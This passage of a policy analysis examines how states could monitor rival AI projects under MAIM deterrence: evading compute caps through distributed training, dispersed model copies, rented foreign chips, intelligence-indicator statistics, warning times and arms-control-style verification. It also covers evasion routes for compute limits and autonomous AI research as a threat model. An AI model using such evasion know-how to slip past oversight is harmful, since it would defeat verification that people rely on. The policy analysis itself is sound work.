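The last column is lower in the larger runs because small sites lack the memory for a large model, so the evader has to train a smaller one for longer than is efficient. Rahman thinks this measure is too harsh, because developers often overtrain models on purpose to make them cheaper to run.

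MIRI's fix is to also cover any cluster with more than 1,280 gigabytes of fast memory, the amount in 16 H100s. Older chips have a lot of memory for their speed, so 50 of Nvidia's A100s hold three times that much while staying under the 16-H100 limit. Under the new rule, an evader would need about five times as many sites to train a model of the same quality. The post says this nearly doubles the cost, while the paper puts the increase at about 50% for a run of 10²⁵ FLOP. Either increase is a small sum for a state.

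The post concludes that an evader would be highly unlikely to keep such an operation secret, partly because it would need tens of thousands of sites. But the paper estimates that even 10²⁶ FLOP takes fewer than 5,000 sites, and that 10²⁵ takes perhaps 170 under the new memory limit, which a state could plausibly manage in secret. The paper, though, overstates the threat when it claims that such networks could match current frontier models. It estimates that 4,706 sites would produce a model only as good as one from a training run about the size of GPT-4's, or a twenty-fourth of Grok 4's compute. Better algorithms could narrow that gap, but they would help frontier developers too.

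All the larger results are extrapolations. Rahman fitted his main factors to experiments with at most 16 copies of models no larger than 16 billion parameters, then extended them to up to 250 times more copies. Covenant-72B did somewhat better than he had predicted, which is encouraging, but his method is still untested at the scale that matters.

Without a treaty, a rival does not have to keep each site under 16 chips. It can use sites of 1,000 or 5,000 chips, which have ample memory for large models and lose far less to drift because there are fewer of them. The rival would therefore be considerably better off than the evader in Rahman's table. Of the measures he recommends, the chip registry, the memory limit and the short-notice inspections all need an agreement.

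### Copies that can run anywhere

Finished models are even harder to watch. Each copy handles its own tasks, so the sites don't need fast links between them. A model with a trillion parameters stored as 8-bit numbers takes up one terabyte, which fits on a pocket-sized disk. Once a copy is loaded, the only traffic is its instructions and answers. Even 10,000 words a second takes about half a megabit per second, less than a video call.

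If each copy of an AI model needs eight chips, 100,000 H100-equivalents can run 12,500 copies, each on a server that draws about 10 kilowatts. These servers could be spread over a hundred buildings or thousands, among others doing ordinary commercial work, and losing one would stop only one copy. A copy of a very large model might need a whole rack, which still fits in a small room.

Dispersed copies can also help improve a model. In *reinforcement learning*, a model attempts many problems, and the developer adjusts it to favor the attempts that worked. Copies of the model can make these attempts anywhere, even if the copies are slightly out of date. For its INTELLECT-2 run, Prime Intellect collected attempts from more than 800 machines over the internet, and the attempts used about four times as much compute as the adjustments. A state could therefore keep a modest cluster for the adjustments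 and spread the rest of the compute over other sites.

The rival's total number of chips still limits how many copies of the model it can run. China's chips, roughly 2.7 million H100-equivalents, could run about 330,000 copies at eight chips each if they were used for nothing else. This limit caps the size of the workforce but doesn't help an intelligence service find it. The service has a better chance while the rival is still training the model on a large cluster, or through sources who know what the copies are for.

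### Chips rented in other countries

Chinese companies also use advanced chips outside China, which a balance of chips inside the country leaves out. In June 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese engineers had flown to Malaysia with suitcases full of hard drives holding training data for a model. Their employer had rented about 300 servers with Nvidia chips there. If each server held eight H100s, the 2,400 chips could reach 10²⁵ FLOP in about four months. In March 2026 the Journal reported that ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, planned to use about 36,000 B200s in Malaysia through a company called Aolani Cloud. That is roughly 80,000 H100-equivalents, about as many as at Horinger.

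A satellite image of a data center in Malaysia can show its power but not its tenant. Knowing the owner may not identify the tenant either. The Wall Street Journal traced about 2,300 Nvidia chips from a California server maker to the Indonesian telecom company Indosat, which installed them in a data center for INF Tech, a Shanghai company, to use. A location check on those chips would correctly place them in Indonesia but would not reveal that a Chinese company was using them.

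American rules have mostly restricted the export of chips rather than their use. Since October 2023, exporters have needed a license to send advanced chips to a company headquartered in China, even if the chips go to a third country. This requirement doesn't cover renting time on someone else's chips, because no chip changes hands. In May 2025 the Commerce Department withdrew a Biden-era rule that would have capped chip exports to most countries, but warned that suppliers may need a license if they know a cloud company's chips will train models for Chinese weapons or military intelligence. Ordinary commercial renting remained legal. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to the use of chips over a network, but the bill still needed the Senate's approval. Malaysia has required permits to export American AI chips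 since July 2025, but these don't restrict foreigners from using chips that stay in Malaysia.

Washington can monitor rented chips in Malaysia more easily than Chinese chips in Inner Mongolia. The data center operator in Malaysia has the contract, payment records and electricity readings, and it depends on American suppliers for its next order, which gives Washington influence over it. A customer can sign through a shell company, but the operator can ask questions and switch the machines off. A government planning a secret bid for dominance would be taking a large risk by running it on rented chips abroad. Beijing has much less influence over the companies that rent chips to American developers, most of which are American.

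Rented compute is more useful to a rival for work that looks commercial. A Chinese company can train an ordinary-looking model in Malaysia over a few months, and its engineers can carry it home on a disk. They can then run or refine the model on Chinese chips whose location foreign analysts don't know.

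## Judging the evidence: false alarms, missed projects and stability

By this stage, an intelligence service has a list of buildings with rough power figures, an estimate of the rival's chips, and a few reports from informants or intercepted messages. Its government wants to know whether any of those buildings holds a project dangerous enough to sabotage. No single piece of evidence is enough to determine that, so the analysts have to combine them.

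### How weak signs add up

In an invented example, a rival has 1,000 large sites, one of which houses a dangerous project. Analysts have an indicator, such as an unusual pattern of chip deliveries, that flags 95% of dangerous sites and 2% of harmless ones. It would flag about 20 of the 999 harmless sites and very likely the dangerous one, so any one flagged site has only about a 5% chance of being dangerous.

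A second indicator of the same quality would wrongly flag only 2% of those 20 sites, and a third only 2% of whatever remained. In terms of odds:

odds after = odds before × (share of dangerous sites flagged ÷ share of harmless sites flagged)

The odds start at 1 to 999, and each positive result multiplies them by 95 ÷ 2, or 47.5. The last column of the table instead uses a 50% chance that a harmless site which has tripped one indicator will trip each of the others.

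| Positive indicators | Confidence if the indicators are independent | Confidence if harmless sites tend to trip several |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 2 | 69% | 8% |
| 3 | 99% | 15% |

Two indicators are independent if a false alarm from one doesn't make a false alarm from the other more likely. Most of the signs in the earlier sections are not independent. A commercial data center that runs chatbots has cooling towers, a large substation, a flat electricity load and recent deliveries of chips, all because it is a large AI data center. Seeing three of these signs is good evidence that the building is full of AI chips, but almost no evidence that anyone inside is making a bid for dominance.

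Several signs can also come from one source. Two allied agencies may pass on reports from the same informant, and Epoch AI's two estimates of chip smuggling both drew on press coverage. A rival can stage or suppress several signs at once. Analysts who already suspect a site tend to read the next ambiguous detail as confirmation, as with the guards and cranes near Beijing. One source who knows what the staff are working on therefore adds more than a fourth measurement of the power supply.

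The example also assumes that a dangerous project exists. If the chance that the rival has one is only one in ten, two independent positives give 18% confidence instead of 69%, and three give 91%.

If analysts require all three indicators to be positive, they miss about one dangerous site in seven, because such a site trips all three only 86% of the time. If they accept any two, they miss less than 1% of dangerous sites, but they also flag about 1.2 harmless sites on average, and their confidence that a flagged site is dangerous drops to 46%. Concealment makes missed projects much more likely. With a 95% catch rate, a clean result cuts the odds that a site is dangerous by a factor of about 20. If hiding lowers the catch rate to 30%, a clean result cuts the odds by a factor of only 1.4, so the analysts learn almost nothing.

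How much confidence a government needs depends on which mistake it fears more. If it simply weighs the expected costs, it should act when:

confidence > cost of a wrongful attack ÷ (cost of a wrongful attack + cost of a missed project)

Leaders who think a missed project is 25 times as bad as an attack on a harmless site would attack once they saw about a 4% chance that a site hosted such a project. A single indicator would be enough for them, and 20 of the 21 sites on their target list would be harmless. Jason Ross Arnold, writing in AI Frontiers in August 2025, describes how such a false alarm could happen. Washington sees China stockpiling advanced chips, concludes that it is surging ahead and launches sabotage, when China was only preparing a national cloud computing service. He also describes the opposite error, in which American agencies fail to notice a powerful new model design and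 China wins. He fears that leaders who expect a rival to dominate them forever will consider an attack the smaller risk.

The formula leaves out the option of waiting for better evidence, which any sensible government would prefer if it had time.

### What a known site does not reveal

Even if the analysts are sure that a campus is full of AI chips in heavy use, they still don't know which model its operators are working on, who will use it or how good it will be.

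The activity that most worries MAIM's defenders is an *intelligence recursion*, which *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) defines as fully autonomous AI research and development, as opposed to the AI-assisted research that companies do today. Thousands of copies of a model would design their successors. From orbit, or in hourly electricity records, those copies would be hard to distinguish from copies answering customers' questions.

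A state that knew what a rival's model was for would still not know what it could do. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) points out that abilities advance together, so a model trained to write better software will probably also be better at AI research. Stolen plans that mention only a coding assistant would therefore offer little reassurance. Developers have been unable to predict how good their own next model would be at finding software vulnerabilities. They can also extend a finished model's abilities through post-training and through software that lets it use tools and work through long tasks. A foreign government has to judge these abilities from outside, partly from the private opinions of the developers it spies on.

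The best-known surprise of this kind is R1, a model the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. According to Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *DeepSeek Points Toward U.S.-China Cooperation, Not a Race*, it matched recent American reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 and caused something of a panic in the United States. President Trump called it a wake-up call. Arnold cites a report in The Cipher Brief, a national security publication, that senior officials in both the Biden and Trump administrations professed surprise, which suggested that the intelligence agencies had not properly warned them.

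Watching data centers would not have given much warning of DeepSeek's R1. Based on MIRI's estimate of its training compute, 1,000 H100-equivalents could have trained R1 in about four months, at a site far too small for satellites to detect reliably. But R1 was hardly a secret. DeepSeek had shown a preview in November 2024, and in December it published V3, the model R1 builds on, with a long technical report. Officials could have read about the work, but they lacked a good judgment of its importance. R1 also matched a model that OpenAI had first shown four months earlier, so it is better evidence of how little compute a follower needs to catch up than of how a state could take the lead unseen.

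Outsiders have a different blind spot about American companies. The America First Policy Institute's *Under the Radar* describes how these companies use models internally for weeks or months before anyone outside hears of them. It estimates that in early 2026 the best undisclosed models were about two months ahead of the public ones. OpenAI, for example, announced its o3 model in December 2024 and released it four months later. The companies use such models for their own research, where AI already does much of the work. Anthropic reports that AI wrote more than 80% of its production code in the second quarter of 2026.

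In June 2026 the US government took two steps to control powerful models, and the institute thinks both left this gap open. An executive order set up a voluntary scheme in which the government can test a model for up to 30 days before its developer gives it to outside partners. Ten days later the Commerce Department barred Anthropic from providing two of its models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, to foreigners, but it relaxed the ban by the end of the month. A model that never leaves the company may escape both controls, and reports suggest that a successor to Mythos finished training that month without facing either. The institute adds that the government has no view into some leading developers, such as Safe Superintelligence, which has never released a model.

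The institute supports the Trump administration and wants it to have more access to these companies, so it has reason to stress the gap. The executive order provides for some coordination on models under development, though how much is unclear. Washington can still subpoena these companies, which a foreign intelligence service can't do. An analyst in Beijing who judges American AI by its public products is probably at least two months behind.

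### How much warning each kind of project gives

Warning time, the interval between the first detectable sign of a project and its success, varies widely depending on what the rival has to do. The table uses the chip assumptions from earlier sections.

| What the rival does | Earliest sign from outside | Time left until it succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| Builds a 1,000 MW campus | Cleared land | 1 to 3.6 years, then the training run |
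| Repeats Grok 4's training run on 100,000 H100s it already has | Perhaps a steadier electricity load | Less than 5 months |
| Trains with 10²⁷ FLOP at New Carlisle or Colossus 2 | The same, if anything | 3 to 5 weeks |
| Sets finished models to work on AI research | Probably none without an inside source | Disputed, from days to years |
| Discovers a much better algorithm | None without an inside source | Possibly none |

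The watchers need some of this time to notice the sign, work out what it means and persuade their leaders to act. Suppose they take a month to notice that a campus is under heavy load and two more to learn from a source what it is training, and their leaders then take a month to decide and prepare. That would use up 120 of the 145 days in a Grok 4-sized run. A five-week run would be over before they knew what it was.

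Real decisions can be just as slow. Israel took several months to bomb the Syrian reactor after it reportedly got photographs taken inside, even though the target was a single building in a much weaker country. A strike on a nuclear-armed rival would surely take more thought.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that intelligence services already spy on rival AI projects and military cyber units already prepare ways to disrupt them. Preparation would shorten the last step in the example but do less to shorten the two months of interpretation. It also requires hackers to keep their access to the right network until they need it.

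David Abecassis thinks a recursion could take days or weeks, too little time for rivals to react. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections put it at months to years, which would leave plenty of time to disrupt it. Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence) adds a reason why the dangerous cases may also be visible. If AI improves very slowly, the United States may never get a decisive lead, so China has nothing to prevent. If it improves extremely fast, China is caught unawares. If it takes months to years, China would probably notice.

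Nobody has observed a recursion, so these are forecasts. Even if Hendrycks and Khoja are right about how long one would last, a watcher would also have to know when it began. MIRI expects AI's help to researchers to grow smoothly, which would let a state approach full automation in steps too small to provoke a response. Anthropic's 80% figure describes a company partway to full automation. A rival that learned the figure would not know whether the company's next model would fully automate its research.

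Sabotage in the last weeks might also achieve little. Developers save copies of a model throughout training, so they can resume from the last good copy after an attack. *Refining MAIM* draws on its author's experience of tabletop exercises in which the United States and China regularly sabotaged each other's AI projects. Both sides slowed down, but espionage, cyberattacks and missiles never stopped development. The sample of games is small, but it suggests that a government which decides late can expect to delay a project rather than stop it. It would do better to act while a campus is under construction, when it has the most time, although it would then have the least evidence of what the campus is for.

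### Which objections survive the reply

Several groups criticized MAIM over these problems within months of its publication. *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025), a commentary for the research organization RAND, was the first, on 13 March. Hendrycks and Khoja answered most of the critics in September. Their reply and Arnold's essay both appeared in AI Frontiers, which Hendrycks edits and his Center for AI Safety funds.

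Arnold lists four problems with observation. He considers the most basic to be that compute, chips and data centers are poor proxies for progress. He wants agencies to track new algorithms, new model designs, more efficient uses of data, talent and energy just as closely. Hendrycks and Khoja don't dispute that states see each other poorly, but they say this would make any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. That is true, but it doesn't help a government decide whether to attack, so it doesn't answer Arnold's objection. The objection applies more strongly to a follower like DeepSeek, which can avoid detection more easily than a state trying to pull far ahead.

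**Rapid progress.** This is Arnold's second problem, and the dispute over the length of a recursion leaves it open.

**Scattered development.** Arnold counts at least a dozen laboratories developing frontier models in the United States, some spread over several sites, plus several more in Europe. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that frontier development needs billions of dollars of hardware, in data centers so large and hot that a state can't easily put them underground. The satellite record supports this for today's largest projects, but the argument becomes less convincing as the compute needed for a given capability falls and training over slow links improves. The original MAIM paper expressed the hope that AI-assisted verification would take over by then, but Arnold objects that nobody has built it and that it may come too late.

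Arnold's last problem is that espionage can escalate. The reply doesn't answer this directly and only remarks that states spy on each other anyway. This problem is discussed below with the other risks of spying.

**The comparison with nuclear weapons.** In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney list seven features that make nuclear deterrence stable. An attack crosses an unmistakable red line, the victim sees it coming and knows who is responsible, the victim's weapons would survive, its counterattack would work, its weapons don't launch themselves, and everyone understands all this. They find that MAIM lacks four of these features and that the other three are uncertain.

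Hendrycks and Khoja answer that this is the wrong test. Nuclear deterrence threatens to retaliate after an attack, while MAIM threatens to disable a project before it succeeds. A saboteur doesn't need a surviving arsenal, and a developer who expects to lose its project may hold back even if it would never learn who was responsible. This is a good answer on retaliation and attribution, but it makes the other two points more serious, because a state that acts in advance has only its own interpretation of a rival's project to go on, rather than missiles on its radar.

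Critics say that no particular development would clearly justify an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja propose the intelligence recursion as a red line and argue that vague lines can deter too. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response. They have never said exactly how destructive it would have to be, yet no rival has taken down the power grid. Delaney similarly notes that NATO countries have no precise rule for shooting down Russian aircraft that cross their borders, but Russia would probably be bolder if it knew that they never would.

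These examples show that a deterrent threat can be vague, but in both the defender can see the act. A blackout is obvious and a jet appears on radar, so the only doubt is about the response. With AI, both the act and the response are in doubt. The objection is therefore narrower, but it still holds. States could live with a loosely worded red line, but not with one whose crossing they can't detect.

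Hendrycks and Khoja add that if other communication fails, a state can use an early act of sabotage to warn its rival that it has gone too far. But large training runs break down every few hours anyway, as Meta's did for Llama 3, so engineers could mistake sabotage for another broken part, or a nervous government could make the opposite mistake.

MIRI objects that using the threat of sabotage to obtain inspections is circular. A threat needs a red line the state can monitor, and monitoring it requires the transparency the state is asking for. Hendrycks and Khoja don't address this directly. Their closest answer is that a rival that ignores demands for openness and protects its projects against attack will have confirmed its belligerent intentions.

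Refusing inspections is weak evidence that a state has a dangerous project. States with harmless projects also have commercial and military secrets, and any state that expects sabotage will protect its data centers. If 95% of governments with a dangerous project would refuse inspections, but so would 80% of those without one, a refusal multiplies the odds that a government has a dangerous project by only about 1.2. MIRI's objection stands unless states find something else to bargain with.

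The RAND commentary argues that each side would watch the other obsessively, never sure when the critical moment had come, and that the result could be "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror", a phrase Mazarr later quoted in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the fear comes from the race itself, and that MAIM would reduce it through agreed steps of escalation, talks about red lines and verification.

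Some evidence supports their claim that MAIM didn't create the danger of attack. Axios' *Seeing the future of AI — through a board game* (2025) reports on a simulation that predates MAIM, in which teams play governments and companies in an AI race. Governments that thought they were falling behind sometimes used military force to stop the leader, without a doctrine that called for it. The players had no real cities to lose, so the game probably overstates how readily heads of state would attack.

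The RAND objection still applies at the start of this standoff. Hendrycks and Khoja themselves say that minimal forms of MAIM need no new treaty, but that the more stable forms include verification and enforcement. Until verification exists, states would threaten and suspect each other without the most important measure meant to calm them. They could hold talks about red lines before then, and those talks are the best part of the reply for an unverified standoff.

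Mazarr doubts that superintelligence will give one state absolute power at a single moment, the premise that makes observation so urgent. He expects it to emerge through many small steps, unevenly across fields. Scientific discoveries would still need testing, and new weapons would still need factories. If he is right, a state that misses a rival's project would fall some months behind in one field, which is no reason for war. He reports that neither American nor Chinese officials seem to expect a sudden, decisive shift, but he accepts that a single dramatic threshold could change their minds. This is the strongest argument that poor observation may be tolerable, but it depends on a forecast about AI that satellites and spies can't confirm in advance.

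Delaney gives a 70% chance that China would expect an American superintelligence to disempower it, a 60% chance that it would then sabotage American AI enough to delay it by at least six months, and a 60% chance that the United States would then back down. Multiplying these figures, which are one researcher's judgments, gives about a 25% chance that MAIM describes the world accurately. Delaney adds that even if such a standoff emerged, it would depend crucially on verification to survive, since each side would otherwise feel pressure to break out first.

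Instead, MIRI proposes moving the red line to something outsiders can see, such as chip production or the concentration of compute. National intelligence could watch such a line far better than it could watch for a recursion. But existing commercial campuses already have more than a million H100-equivalents, so a low limit would put dozens of ordinary data centers in violation on the first day. MIRI accepts that its approach would delay advanced AI altogether, along with its benefits.

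### An open society and a closed one

China can probably watch American AI projects more easily than the United States can watch Chinese ones. Arnold describes security as shockingly lax even at the biggest American laboratories. Chinese companies have close ties to their government, and Chinese security services face far fewer restrictions on watching their own citizens. Delaney expects that American companies won't be able to stop China from following their technical work. Beijing can also learn from public permits and grid documents without spying.

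The America First Policy Institute raises the possibility that a foreign state could steal an undisclosed model that the US government had never seen. Beijing might then know more than Washington about an American company's best work. In a crisis, American officials could hardly reassure China about a project they knew nothing about, and Chinese leaders might not believe they were unaware of it. The institute also estimates that more than half of the researchers at the top companies are foreign nationals, and it treats the Chinese among them as an insider threat. Nationality is a very poor indicator because, as with the 1,000 sites, nearly everyone flagged is harmless.

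The United States has advantages of its own. Leading Chinese companies increasingly publish their models, so American researchers can download them and measure how good they are. Because China depends on foreign chips, Washington can also roughly estimate the most compute China could have, whereas the American stock is so large that Beijing can't tell which buildings hold millions of its chips.

Openness also produces false alarms. According to Arnold, all the major American laboratories say they are aiming for human-level AI or superintelligence, while the leading Chinese ones speak of national leadership by 2030. An analyst who took these statements literally would conclude that the American laboratories were seeking dominance and that China was pursuing an industrial policy. But some of the American statements are sincere plans and others are meant for investors, and an outsider can't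 easily tell which.

Good information does not guarantee a good judgment either. Delaney notes that influential people in China are more likely than those in the United States to doubt that today's language models will lead to superintelligence. Those in China who doubt this might read an accurate report from inside an American laboratory and fail to act on it.

Stability doesn't require both states to see equally well, because they need to see different things. The state that is behind needs to notice if the leader is breaking away, while the leader mostly needs to rule out being suddenly overtaken. If the United States is ahead, this difference in visibility is better for stability than the reverse would be, because China needs the clearer view and has it, while the limit on Chinese compute gives Washington some reassurance.

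It has three weaknesses. First, a large algorithmic advance in China could make the compute ceiling irrelevant. Second, the two sides are unequally deterred, because a government that controls its laboratories and press can hope to keep a project secret, while an American company can hardly expect to. Third, more than two states are involved. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that a country with a weak AI program, such as Russia, might prefer outright war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' projects or stealing their best models.

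Governments could also choose to end the arrangement. Mazarr proposes that the United States promise not to attack Chinese AI, learn as much as it can about Chinese progress, and make its own AI industry resilient by hiding, dispersing and defending parts of it. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller 2026), inspired by the developments that stabilized the nuclear rivalry, also recommends resilience to deter conflict. A project that can survive an attack gives its owner less reason to panic. But if Beijing adopted the same policy, each side would try to see more while showing less, and both would probably end up knowing less than they do now. Delaney advises anyone who prefers MAIM to an American race to do the opposite, leaving data centers in remote places and not pursuing the highest level of cybersecurity, so that rivals can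 see what is happening. Few companies or governments would accept the greater risk of theft.

### Spying that alarms and spying that steals

A monitoring flight nearly caused disaster in the Cold War. On 27 October 1962, at the height of the Cuban missile crisis, an American U-2 collecting air samples to detect Soviet nuclear tests strayed into Soviet airspace because of a navigation error. Soviet fighters took off to intercept it, and American fighters took off to protect it. The Soviets had no way to know the intrusion was a mistake. The superpowers did come to tolerate some of each other's spying, but Arnold considers it an open question whether the United States and China would do the same over AI.

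Spying on a training run is more provocative than photographing a missile base, because the same access serves several purposes. A hacker who can read a developer's training records may also be able to copy the model or corrupt it. A company that discovers the intruder can't tell whether it has found an observer, a thief or a saboteur, and in a MAIM standoff its government has reason to assume the worst. Evidence of a rival's restraint is also hard to trust if it comes from a hacked network. Arnold warns that states will spread false information to make themselves look further behind, and a developer that has found an intruder could leave the access open and feed the intruder falsely reassuring records.

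Theft might calm a rival for a while. Wildeford and Delaney point out that if China could steal American models, it could stay competitive without developing its own. A defender of MAIM replied in the comments under their article that theft is arguably a kind of maiming, since it narrows the gap between the two states. In a later essay, Delaney doubts how far this goes, because China has less compute to run and improve stolen models. A victim that discovers the theft will also tighten its security, so the thief will lose its view of the next model.

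Satellites avoid most of these problems because a camera in orbit can't copy or damage a model, but they also can't show what the model can do. A rival has most reason to fear the people and programs that could find that out.

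## Using the interim to reach inspections

The United States and the Soviet Union signed their first limits on long-range nuclear missiles in 1972 and checked compliance mainly by satellite. They did not agree to regular inspections of each other's missile sites until 1987. Governments watching rival AI projects are at an earlier stage because they have no agreed limits to check. Like the superpowers, they could use the interim to secure inspections, but only if the projects they fear stay large enough to detect until then.

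### From satellites in 1972 to inspectors in 1987

Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed two agreements in Moscow on 26 May 1972. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty limited defenses against missiles. The Interim Agreement froze the number of launchers for long-range missiles for five years while negotiators worked on a fuller treaty. In both, each side promised to check compliance with its own national technical means, not to interfere with the other's, and not to impede them through deliberate concealment. The promise about concealment exempted existing construction practices, so both sides could keep building submarines under cover.

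The negotiators limited things that satellites could count. A missile silo is large, takes a long time to dig, and doesn't move. The Interim Agreement left out missiles on mobile launchers, which can drive away between satellite passes. It also left out warheads, because a satellite can't see how many are under a missile's nose cone. The United States had begun replacing single-warhead missiles with the Minuteman III, which carried three, and by 1975 it had put 550 of them in silos. Those silos then held 1,650 warheads, with no change in the number of launchers.

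SALT II, a treaty the two countries signed in 1979 but never ratified, dealt with this by assuming the worst. If a country had ever tested a type of launcher with a multiple-warhead missile, every launcher of that type counted as holding such a missile. At two Soviet missile fields, launchers for single-warhead and multiple-warhead missiles looked alike, so Moscow agreed to count them all as multiple-warhead launchers.

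The two sides could also question each other through the Standing Consultative Commission, a joint body they set up in 1972 that met in private. In 1973 American satellites spotted new silos of an unfamiliar design at Soviet missile fields, which would have broken the freeze if they were for missiles. The Soviet delegates replied that they were launch-control bunkers, and the State Department told Congress in 1978 that later intelligence had confirmed this. The Soviets also complained about shelters that American crews had put over silos during construction, and the United States made the shelters about half as large.

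Talks did not resolve every dispute. In 1983 American satellites found a huge radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, where the ABM Treaty did not allow an early-warning radar. Soviet officials insisted that it was for tracking spacecraft, and its purpose remained in dispute until they admitted the violation in 1989.

In 1986 Moscow accepted a few inspections of military exercises under a European agreement. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of December 1987 went much further. It banned ground-launched missiles with ranges from 500 to 5,500 kilometers, and each side gave the other a list of its missiles and their locations, which inspectors then checked. A factory at Votkinsk, in Russia, was the hardest case because it still made a permitted long-range missile whose first stage resembled that of a banned one. American inspectors therefore kept a permanent post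 at the gate, though they could not enter the plant. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, MIRI's draft treaty, notes that the INF Treaty allowed such posts for up to thirteen years, and that inspectors could weigh and sometimes x-ray large vehicles as they left.

### How far the comparison holds

Data centers are hard to monitor from outside for much the same reason as missile silos. Google could replace the chips in an old hall in Omaha, much as a Minuteman III could go into an old silo.

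States could adopt a counting rule like the one in SALT II and treat every hall as if it held the most efficient chips on the market. Huawei's Horinger campus would then count as about 200,000 H100-equivalents instead of 81,000. China would be unlikely to accept a rule that more than doubled its official total unless it expected to get better chips soon. The United States would lose much less, because its newest halls already hold those chips.

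The rule for launchers also relied on observable flight tests, which AI lacks. Missiles have to fly before anyone can trust them, and each side tracked the other's test flights with radars and ships and counted the dummy warheads they released. The nearest equivalent in AI is a training run, which happens indoors, and the developer can test the finished model indoors too.

Chips can also be switched to a different use far more easily than warheads can. A data center can answer customers' questions one day and start training a new model the next, so even a perfect count of chips wouldn't show whether they are being used for training, which is the more worrying question. Counting still helps, because a state without enough chips can't do the training at all.

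The largest difference is that AI projects change faster than missile silos did. The number of silos changed slowly, and a silo that the Americans missed in 1972 was still there to find in 1974. At the rates of algorithmic progress given earlier, a project that needs 100,000 H100-equivalents today could, within about two years, need too few chips for satellites to detect it reliably, although projects at the frontier will stay visible for longer. A fifteen-year interim might therefore still work for watching the leading projects, but it would not stop a rival from gaining a particular capability.

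### Promises that would make watching easier

Several agreements short of inspection would help the watchers, and most have a precedent.

| Measure | What it would improve | What it would leave open | Precedent or proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| No interference with satellites | A steady supply of images | Anything indoors | 1972 agreements; MIRI's draft |
| No deliberate concealment | Disguised or buried halls become violations | Ordinary roofs | 1972 agreements; MIRI's draft |
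| Exchanged lists of large sites | Less searching; an unlisted site is suspicious in itself | Sites below the size limit | START I (1991); MIRI's draft |
| Notice of construction and chip shipments | More warning; fewer surprises | New uses of old sites | Washington Naval Treaty (1922), for replacement warships; MIRI's draft, for chips |
| Notice of large training runs | Openly planned runs cause less alarm | Runs that nobody announces | MIRI's draft |
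| A channel for questions | A quick answer about an odd site | Lies | Standing Consultative Commission; MIRI's draft |

MIRI puts some of these in the treaty and others in an earlier stage, before any limits. In that stage, the United States and China would confidentially tell each other once a year about their most consequential AI systems, the hardware those systems run on, and the location and capacity of their data centers. They would also announce training runs above an agreed size. MIRI presents this as one path talks might take and does not recommend it as a plan.

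The promise not to interfere with satellites would be the easiest to make, because both countries depend on satellites and neither would have to reveal anything new. It would help most in a crisis, when a government that suddenly lost its view of a rival's campuses would probably suspect an attack or a final push for dominance.

A ban on concealment is harder to write. Amazon's standard design already prevents estimates based on cooling equipment, though Amazon isn't hiding anything. If the ban exempted existing construction practices, as in 1972, a state could copy that design for a secret project and call it normal. Negotiators would do better to name the practices they object to, such as burying a cooling system or putting an AI cluster in a building registered as a factory.

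Exchanged lists would help most, because a single unlisted site could then prove that the rival had broken its promise. In the earlier example, a project is split over 100 small sites, and the watcher can expect to find two. Without a list, the watcher would learn almost nothing from those two. If the rival had promised to list every site of that size, finding even one that was unlisted would prove a violation. The rival wouldn't know which sites the watcher had already found, so it couldn't safely leave any off. This works only if the minimum size for listing is low enough, since a list of sites above 10,000 H100-equivalents would leave out a hundred sites of 1,000.

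A state that declares its data center sites also gives its rivals a list of targets. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* acknowledges this risk but points out that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were. Those countries also had missiles on submarines, which could survive an attack on the bases. A state in a MAIM standoff has no comparable backup, and its rivals are openly considering sabotage. MIRI sees the exposure as an advantage because chips in a few declared places are easier to watch and, if necessary, to disable, but a government that wants its AI program to survive an attack will see it as a disadvantage.

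Advance notice of new buildings would give other states an innocent explanation before they saw construction. The notice could also include the date the roof will close, so that a satellite can photograph the floor plan first. Similarly, under the INF Treaty, either side could ask the other to open the shelter roofs at bases for certain mobile missiles within six hours and bring the missiles out for satellites to see.

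When one state raises a concern about a suspicious site, MIRI's draft gives the other 36 hours to acknowledge it and five days to explain. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows ten days. With a five-day limit, an explanation could be due during even the five-week training run described earlier. The explanation doesn't prove anything by itself, but it commits the state to an account that satellites and informants can check, as happened with the Soviet control bunkers.

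These promises would do little to protect the most informative sources, spies and hackers. The 1972 agreements protected only monitoring that was consistent with international law, and no government would promise to leave them alone. MIRI's first stage also includes a pledge not to be the first to use AI-driven cyberattacks on power grids and other critical infrastructure. This pledge would calm both sides, but it would also rule out some of the attacks on power plants that Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang list among the ways to stop a rival's project.

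### What inspectors would need, and how soon

Some kinds of formal verification could start within months, while others don't exist yet. MIRI takes its development times for chips from a 2024 CNAS report by Onni Aarne and colleagues.

| Step | Estimated time | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Declare every cluster above 16 H100-equivalents | 120 days after a treaty enters into force | MIRI's draft |
| Develop monitors that sit outside the chips | Several months of focused work at best | Harack and colleagues |
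| Develop chip features that a capable state can't secretly defeat | Two to five years | Aarne and colleagues |
| Add those features to chips already in use | One to two more years, if states already track the chips | MIRI's draft |
| Verify rules on data-center computations as a whole | Five years of serious effort | Harack and colleagues |

More than a year after Aarne's report, MIRI knew of no significant progress on the chip features, so it proposes starting without them. States would gather their chips into declared facilities, where inspectors would have continuous access and tamper-proof cameras would monitor the machines. Halls that only run finished models could have slow cables between the chips, since training with ordinary methods needs fast ones. Inspectors can check cables much more easily than computations, although the methods described earlier for training over slow links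 would weaken this check.

The difference between MIRI's 120 days and Harack's five years is mostly a difference over secrets. An inspector with free access to a data center can learn a great deal, but might also learn how to copy the model, which is worth far more than the building. Harack and colleagues want checks that reveal whether a state is complying and nothing else. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* describes how such a check might work:

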